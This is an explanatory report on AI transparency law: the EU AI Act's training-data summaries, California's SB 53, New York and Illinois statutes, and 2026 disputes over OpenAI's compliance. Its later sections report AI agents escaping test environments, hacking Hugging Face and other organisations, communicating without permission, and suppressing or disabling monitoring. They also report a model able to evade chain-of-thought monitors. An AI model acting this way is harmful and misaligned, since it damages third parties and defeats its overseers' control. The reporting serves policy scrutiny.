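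Blankvoort and colleagues looked first for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that month that they were still working out what the rules required, and Mistral hadn't replied. These companies have until 2027 to publish summaries for their older models, but that deadline doesn't apply to newer ones such as Google's Gemini 3, which came out in November 2025. The researchers may also have missed some summaries, because the Act provides no central register like ClinicalTrials.gov. They had to look through company websites, model repositories and search results, and Bria's summary was a PDF on Google Drive.

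In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the same researchers suggested that large developers were exploiting the year without enforcement. They have an interest in the matter, since Gahntz works for Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, but their explanation fits the timing better than Google's and OpenAI's. The template is short, and a Swiss public project had already completed it to a high standard. Still, Google and OpenAI did not claim to be exempt. They conceded in their reply that they owed the document, as Google had with its "forthcoming" model card.

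### What rights-holders wanted to know

Copyright owners were supposed to be among the main beneficiaries. EU law lets them reserve their rights by telling developers not to mine their work for data, but they can't enforce this without knowing which developers used which works. Privacy regulators and researchers have a similar problem.

At the end of July 2025, dozens of organizations representing authors, performers, publishers and record companies complained that the template and the code failed to give them meaningful protection. Their main difficulty is that the template has developers list websites and datasets, not individual works. If a developer scrapes 200,000 domains and lists the 20,000 that supplied the most content, a poet whose work appeared only in a small online magazine will probably not find the magazine on the list. A freelance journalist may find a newspaper she wrote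 for but still can't tell whether the developer copied her articles.

Planas Bou (2025) reported in *Europa abre la puerta a nuevas demandas contra los gigantes* that developers had mostly refused to reveal their training data, calling it a trade secret. The Act partly accommodates them. One of its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, calls for a summary of the data that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The AI Office received more than 430 responses when it consulted on general-purpose models in 2024, according to the European Commission, but Blankvoort and colleagues complain that the Commission settled the final template for the summary in private. Outsiders therefore can't see why it chose some fields and rejected others.

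The trade-secret argument is reasonable for some facts. How a developer filters its data and how much of each source it uses may well affect a model's quality, and rivals could copy those choices. A list of websites reveals much less, especially without the proportions, so developers who withhold even a rough list probably fear copyright suits more than competition. OpenAI told British legislators in January 2024 that it would be impossible to train leading models without copyrighted material.

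The rights-holders are right that the summary won't settle whether a developer used a particular book or song. But it could give them grounds to ask, which they lacked when companies disclosed nothing. That benefit depends on the largest developers publishing a summary.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after its powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked about security, independent outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. It asked for the missing summaries and an explanation of how the companies follow copyright law.

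Mondaq reports that the second group alone included more than 30 companies. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier gave the same figure for the requests on both subjects together. On either count, many developers still had no summary a year after the duty began. There may be more, because a company without a summary could have avoided this set of requests by talking to the AI Office, which prefers to start with such talks. It is unclear how many of the largest developers had published a summary by then.

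The security questions followed several incidents over the summer. In mid-July an agent running on OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed that three of its models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests, as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports. Regnier would not name the recipients, saying these were simple requests for information. But in October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Chinese companies hadn't signed the code, and Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for their models. A binding request puts them under the same pressure as the American companies, at least if they want to sell in Europe.

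The Commission also wants to check some answers for itself. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models. It could use them to check safety claims, as the EPA used air monitors to check factories' pollution reports. Testing a finished model seldom reveals everything that went into it, so for training data the AI Office has to rely on documents and on the threat of a fine for misleading answers.

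As of 11 October, the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law. No fine or formal finding against any developer of a general-purpose model had been publicly reported by then. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply.

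## 2025 and 2026: California's SB 53 and the state laws that followed

On 9 July 2025, California state senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, until then a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, to require the largest AI companies to publish their safety policies and risk evaluations. xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report the same day. Wiener's press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, described the new duties as writing into law voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. California was the first state to pass a law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

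### From safety rules to disclosure

Wiener had tried to impose safety rules directly a year earlier. His bill SB 1047 would have applied to models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed an outside auditor and a way to shut a model down, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer whose model killed someone or destroyed property could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offense, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill.

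Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although a small, specialized model might be just as dangerous. He also said it could give the public "a false sense of security". He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do, and asked a group of experts for advice. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

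The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025 and recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". The group argued that developers know more about their models than anyone else, so the state should have them disclose what they know. The state might have benefited in the same way from learning earlier what tobacco companies knew about lung cancer. Independent evaluations, incident reports and whistleblowers would help the state check the developers' disclosures. The group did not endorse any bill.

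Wiener based his July amendments on this report, but legislators narrowed the bill before the final vote in September. The Assembly committee listed the changes.

| | Earlier version of SB 53 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Highest fine | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Annual revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
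| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Who could change the law's scope | The attorney general | The legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

Most of these changes made it harder to verify what companies say. Without audits, nobody outside a company routinely checks its claims, and outside testers who find a problem lack the protection that employees have.

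Anthropic supported the bill, along with labor unions and many AI safety groups. It told the Assembly committee that SB 53 would formalize what it and several competitors already did, and that without a law, developers might cut back on disclosure to compete. Anthropic gave up little by supporting the bill, since it already published a safety framework and system cards, and the law would hold less forthcoming rivals to the same standard. But its worry about competition was reasonable given that year's late and missing reports.

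The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They argued that the duties should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's revenue, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. The argument was odd for groups that wanted a lighter law, because accepting it would have brought more companies under the full duties. Still, the governor's experts had also warned against thresholds based on developer size. The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

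*Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes a legislative finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient. The finding shows that legislators thought a disclosure norm existed but was too weak to rely on. It is not neutral evidence, because they had a reason to present their bill as a modest step.

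### Who has to do what

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training. If a developer and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in annual revenue, the developer is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
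|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
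| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |
| Pay up to $1 million for breaking the disclosure rules | No | Yes |

As the last row shows, the penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so SB 53 sets no fine for smaller developers that fail to meet their duties. The 1997 law on clinical trial registration had the same weakness, and many sponsors ignored the law.

Because the threshold is a fixed amount of computing power, a company can't avoid the law by saying that a model is not its best. OpenAI said it didn't publish a safety report on GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". That reason would fail under SB 53 if the model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. But outsiders often can't tell whether a model exceeds the threshold, because most leading developers don't disclose how much computing power they use for training. The Department of Technology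 must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether people outside a company can verify that the law covers it.

The law mainly addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The main duties therefore don't cover bias, privacy violations or harm to one user at a time, even if the total harm is large.

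### What the public receives

A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of model weights, and risks from internal deployment. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of them. The developer must review its framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

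Frontier developers must publish the transparency report before or when they release the model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A small developer could cover all this in half a page without mentioning risk. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and anything else they did to follow their framework.

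A company can put this information in a system card, so the leading developers didn't need a new document. The deadline was the bigger change, because once a company has made a covered model available to outsiders, it can no longer answer that its report is "forthcoming", as Google did in 2025. SB 53 exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company might try to stretch this exemption to cover a public preview, but that would be hard to defend if anyone could use the preview for everyday work.

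Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore see that information has been removed, which they often couldn't when companies decided for themselves what to put in a system card.

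SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

### What only the state receives

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they give the office another reasonable schedule in writing. The summaries are exempt from public records requests.

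Frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office. The law defines four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

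Under SB 53, a model's deception of its developer is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone suffers harm. If thieves stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the law would not require its developer to tell the state until someone was hurt. An agent that broke into another company's computers and copied its files might not be reportable either, unless it had also deceived its developer or done damage on a huge scale. In the September amendments, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to cases of actual harm.

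A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The EU code mostly sets shorter deadlines and also covers serious harm to property.

Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, which must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's. Starting in 2027, the office will publish an annual summary that doesn't name companies.

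SB 53 also protects employees who disclose information about risks or violations. A developer may not silence or punish staff for reporting that they reasonably believe it has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law lists the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with authority over the problem as recipients for these reports, but not journalists. If an employee sues and shows that reporting a danger contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

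These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of law but not necessarily those who report a danger that breaks no law. Large developers must also let safety staff report concerns anonymously inside the company, give those who do monthly updates on their reports, and brief officers and directors every quarter, excluding any whom a report accuses.

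### Companies write the rules they must follow

Under SB 53, each developer decides in its own framework which tests to run and how dangerous a model may be. The law sets neither, but it requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework, so a developer that violates its own framework also breaks the law.

When xAI released a coding model in August 2025 that exceeded the company's own limit on lying, critics could only complain. If a large developer did the same thing with a frontier model today, the attorney general could sue it for failing to follow its framework. If the developer had also claimed to be in compliance, that could be a second violation. The company might answer, as xAI did, that the limit was never meant for coding models, and a judge would have to interpret the framework.

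The drawback is that precise promises are easier to break. The state can enforce a promise that names a test and a threshold, but a developer that says it "may utilize" certain procedures, as xAI did in its August framework, has hardly promised anything. A careful lawyer would therefore tell a company to keep its framework vague. The attorney general could argue that an empty framework doesn't satisfy the law's ten subjects, but the statute requires only that a company describe how it "approaches" each one. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification.

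Specific promises are therefore better evidence of a company's attitude than they were before 2026. SB 53 does not require a developer to commit to a named test with a numerical limit, and a developer that still does so knows the state can hold it to that commitment.

The fine is small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that can owe it, whereas the EU can fine a company 3% of its worldwide turnover. SB 53 also doesn't say whether a report filed a month late counts as one violation or thirty. Only the attorney general can sue. The first disputes over alleged breaches, including the state's suit against OpenAI, came in 2026.

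### The separate law on training data

The California law that requires companies to disclose their training data is AB 2013, not SB 53. According to the summary the California Legislature attached to SB 53, developers of generative AI must post on their websites documentation about their training data when they make a system available to Californians. The duty covers systems released since 1 January 2022, and the first documents were due by 1 January 2026, well before the EU's deadline for older models.

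xAI, which had already declined to sign the EU code's transparency and copyright chapters, has sued to overturn AB 2013. By challenging the law itself, it is contesting the state's right to demand this information at all, which goes further than the excuses companies gave for late safety reports.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 was finished. The bill as passed set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that legislators revise it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New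 York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the technology industry had also pressed for changes.

Hochul signed the revision on 27 March 2026. It repealed the original text and replaced it with one that copies much of SB 53 almost word for word, as the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* shows. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law leaves out the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

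Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It is the first law in the country to require annual outside audits of these companies, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to the Daily Herald.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
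| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Large developers must file a disclosure statement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

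The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the reporting deadline from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), and the fines from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, starting when the developer discovers it. New York allows only 72 hours, and that period can also start earlier, as soon as the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't wait until its investigation is over to report.

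New York also asks developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework, which gives the state a better argument against a vague framework. Its financial regulator can make rules that add detail to the law and will charge large developers for the cost of supervision. The disclosure statement, which they must renew every two years, has to name their main owners and contacts for officials. These statements will give officials a list of the companies that consider themselves covered, which SB 53 doesn't provide.

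Under the version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, must have access to expertise in frontier model safety, and may read unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. These audits would provide the regular check that California removed. But the auditor examines whether a company has met the law's requirements and followed its own framework, so passing the audit would mean little if that framework were vague.

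OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for SB 315 is better evidence of a norm than support for a disclosure rule alone would be, because an auditor may reach conclusions that a company would rather not publish. The two companies may also have preferred three similar state laws to three different ones. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers release their models nationwide. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced similar bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

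### Federal opposition

In 2025, members of Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from President Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill", shortly before Wiener announced his amendments. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes the order as part of a wider dispute over who should govern AI.

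An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Congress could override the state laws by passing its own, which lawyers call preemption, and a court could strike them down if they conflicted with federal law or the Constitution. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and Pritzker signed Illinois's law the next summer. At the signing, Pritzker said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", the Springfield Business Journal reported.

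SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, and the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least about as strict. New York has a similar provision but still requires copies of the reports. The Illinois Senate's version would allow only a federal substitute that also required independent audits. In November 2026 SB 53 was still in force, and no federal law had replaced it.

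### The argument over verification

Some critics feared that Congress would adopt SB 53 unchanged. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks and will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom, who said the law "does a little, not enough".

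Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more favorable in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put the law into practice. They describe an approach in which government trusts companies to manage risks but has the power to verify their claims. They know the policy well but aren't neutral. Singer co-wrote the report by the governor's experts, Cuéllar helped lead that group and now works at Anthropic, and another co-author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

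The statute supports the critics on this point. It gives no agency a specific power to inspect a model, run its own tests or appoint an auditor, and officials mostly receive summaries that the companies write. Singer and colleagues themselves say California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

The trade groups that opposed the bill thought it already required too much. In their letter to the Assembly committee, they called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation. They also considered quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that hackers or foreign governments might steal them from the state. The complaint about paperwork is weak for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, especially as the fine must reflect how serious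 the violation is. The security concern is stronger, because a file of risk assessments from every leading developer would attract attackers. SB 53 requires the office to restrict access to the summaries, but its success will depend on its staff and systems.

Singer and colleagues leave California to decide which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and which incident reports need urgent attention. They also want the state to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research and so help build their successors. Such systems could do much of that research before a company releases anything. At that stage, SB 53 requires no public transparency report, and the state receives only a confidential summary, on a schedule the company may choose.

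## 2026: the first disputes over mandatory disclosure

The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded companies on their Seoul promises, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. Over the summer, the public learned that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. In November, California sued OpenAI, apparently under laws older than SB 53.

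### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). Under SB 53, the state could now fine OpenAI for such a lapse.

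OpenAI said it had complied with the law but called the framework's wording "ambiguous". In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, it had explained that the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI judged that the model lacked this ability. The company has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the opinion of its own experts.

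Several outsiders who read the documents saw no ambiguity, including Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, and, according to Gallagher, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler. Gallagher also points out that OpenAI's introduction to the system card said it was activating the associated safeguards, but page 29 conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI evidently saw the problem before the release. It could have amended the framework and published its reasons, as SB 53 allows. Instead it put the narrower reading in the report on the model that needed it, much as xAI had exempted a coding model from its limit on lying.

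The evidence on autonomy is less clear. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) advertises the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. But a user can steer GPT-5.3-Codex while it works, and finishing a long task isn't necessarily the sort of autonomy OpenAI meant.

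If the dispute reached a court, a judge would have to decide how to interpret an unclear framework. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under SB 53. It covers the same four risks as the EU code. For all of them except harmful manipulation, it describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability.

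In September, about a week after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the Midas Project complained that the company had not published a tier for any major model since May. The models were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and Astra. Their system cards also lacked sections for the four risks, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of a Fortune report.

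OpenAI disputed this and said it published its results in its system cards and safety frameworks. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework. It said that framework remained the basis of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new one explained how its practices fit the regulations.

| Point in dispute | OpenAI's wording in the new framework | What it supports |
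|---|---|---|
| Must OpenAI assign tiers? | "We estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers" | OpenAI may sometimes leave them out |
| Do tiers affect the decision to accept a risk? | "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" | OpenAI should have tiers to review |
| Does every risk have tiers? | Its approach to manipulation "remains exploratory" | There is no tier table for manipulation |
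| Must OpenAI publish them? | "We also publish details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" | It must publish something, but not necessarily a tier |

The Midas Project's claim about tiers is weak because OpenAI never expressly promised to publish a tier for each model. OpenAI's reply also has a problem, since the company chose the newer document as its legal framework, and following the older one doesn't prove that it followed the newer one. OpenAI does write, however, that the two documents together describe its practices.

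Critics have a better argument under SB 53 itself, which requires OpenAI to summarize its catastrophic risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. OpenAI states in the framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, so it must publish a summary of that assessment whether or not it assigns a tier.

The missing tier makes little difference for cyberattacks. OpenAI rated Astra "critical", the highest level in the older Preparedness Framework, and readers can guess that this corresponds to Tier 3 in the newer one. They can't guess the tier for loss of control because, as the Midas Project pointed out, the Preparedness Framework has no separate category for it.

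Under the new framework, a Tier 1 model deceives people only in "narrow, highly prompted scenarios". A Tier 2 model can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI reports that models like Astra "could evade our CoT monitors under adversarial conditions". The evidence comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, which points to Tier 1, but a model that reliably succeeds when told to might belong in Tier 2. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall to violate safety restrictions than a version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI has published some of the evidence, but not its conclusion about which tier Astra belongs in.

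A company with two policies can make its more ambitious promises in the one the state can't enforce. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, calls OpenAI's new framework a "watered-down version" of its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators in the Preparedness Framework, but under the new framework it "may solicit and obtain input" from them. The Preparedness Framework also covers models in use inside the company, while the new framework mostly covers models OpenAI has released.

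Anthropic did something similar shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher reports that it wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards, and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company might still violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements by lying about following its voluntary policy, but not by openly dropping a promise in it.

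### Who disclosed the break-ins, and when

Companies control when they prepare a system card but not when an incident happens. In 2026 at least four developers had to decide when to disclose that their agents had broken into someone else's systems.

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. According to its August technical report, OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

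| Developer and target | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim or government knew | When the public knew | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after earlier warning signs | Hugging Face noticed by 16 July and went to law enforcement | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | The victim |
| OpenAI: Australian government websites | June | Unclear | September | September | Australia's prime minister |
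| Anthropic: three organizations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta: another company | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 6 August | Meta |
| Google: three companies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September | The press |

SBS News reported the Australian case in September under the headline *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*. Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's breaches in July and dated the faulty tests back to April. The Associated Press reported Meta's announcement in a story on SHOOTonline. Google confirmed its case only after a press report, and The Indian Express called it the first known breakout by Google's AI.

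Part of each delay may be due to poor monitoring rather than secrecy, because a company can't disclose an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI took only a day to go public once it had identified its agents. According to AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*, Attorney General Rob Bonta stressed that Hugging Face had noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

OpenAI had also received warnings. In May, employees saw agents that should have been isolated exchanging messages but didn't understand what it meant, according to the coalition Not For Private Gain. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The coalition is critical of OpenAI, but much of this chronology comes from the company's own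 disclosures.

Anthropic and Meta came forward within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. They may have checked their own records, or already known and expected to be found out. Either way, as far as is known, they spoke before anyone else had exposed them. That makes their disclosures better evidence of a sense of obligation than admissions that follow a press report.

### Did SB 53 require a report on Hugging Face?

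SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report to the state. None of them clearly covers the attack on Hugging Face.

| Kind of incident | What happened | Was a report required? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results | Agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. Accounts of the attack mention no theft of weights and no injury | No |
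| A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm | Agents carried out a cyberattack that no human directed, but there are no reports of harm near the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody reported an injury | No |
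| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment and communicated without permission | Arguable |

The fourth kind must meet several requirements, all of them necessary, and the first is that the law covers the model. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, OpenAI said that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 and an "even more capable pre-release model". SB 53 covers frontier models even before release, and OpenAI's strongest models very probably exceed the law's threshold for computing power, though the company doesn't publish the figure.

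OpenAI would also find it hard to use the exception for tests. It had designed the evaluation to measure how well the agents could hack inside the test environment, not to see whether they would deceive OpenAI and escape.

OpenAI would also find it hard to deny that the incident revealed a greater risk, since it publicly called the attack a "warning shot". The company said the attack showed that capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. It might still argue that stealing credentials and copying private code falls far short of a catastrophe as the law defines it.

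The remaining element, deception, is the hardest to establish. An agent can escape from a test environment or use an unauthorized channel without deceiving anyone. Not For Private Gain cites OpenAI's own statement that it had not applied its chain-of-thought monitoring to these tests. The agents could hardly have deceived monitors that weren't running, although they might have misled OpenAI's staff or other controls. Under this definition, a developer that monitors its models less may have fewer incidents to report.

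If the attack qualified, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. The deadline was 4 August if the count began on 20 July. If the suspicious activity of 27 June was already a reportable incident, the deadline was 12 July, the second day of the attack. The public may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report, because the state's annual summaries won't name companies.

An incident that OpenAI disclosed in early October may fit the fourth kind better. The company had discovered that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this deceptively and outside a test, they subverted their developer's monitoring as the definition describes. The state would still have to show that the risk of a catastrophe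 had materially increased.

### OpenAI's proposal for a stricter law

On 21 August, a month after disclosing its part in the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models during training and evaluation, so that they would notice if one hacked into a computer system or read confidential data. It also proposed stricter security rules throughout development, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

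OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, warning in a public letter to Governor Newsom that big companies could absorb the costs of regulation but young ones often could not. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, used the same argument against the new proposal. He said the extra costs could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from competitors, though he acknowledged the safeguards might also be necessary. His objection would be weaker if the new duties applied only to large developers, as many of SB 53's duties do.

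The attack doesn't fully explain OpenAI's change of position, which had begun in the spring. In April, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability if they met basic transparency requirements. In May, it disavowed the shield and endorsed the stricter SB 315, which included outside audits, as Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* recounts. In June, it proposed a federal framework that would write SB 53 and the New York and Illinois measures into national law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

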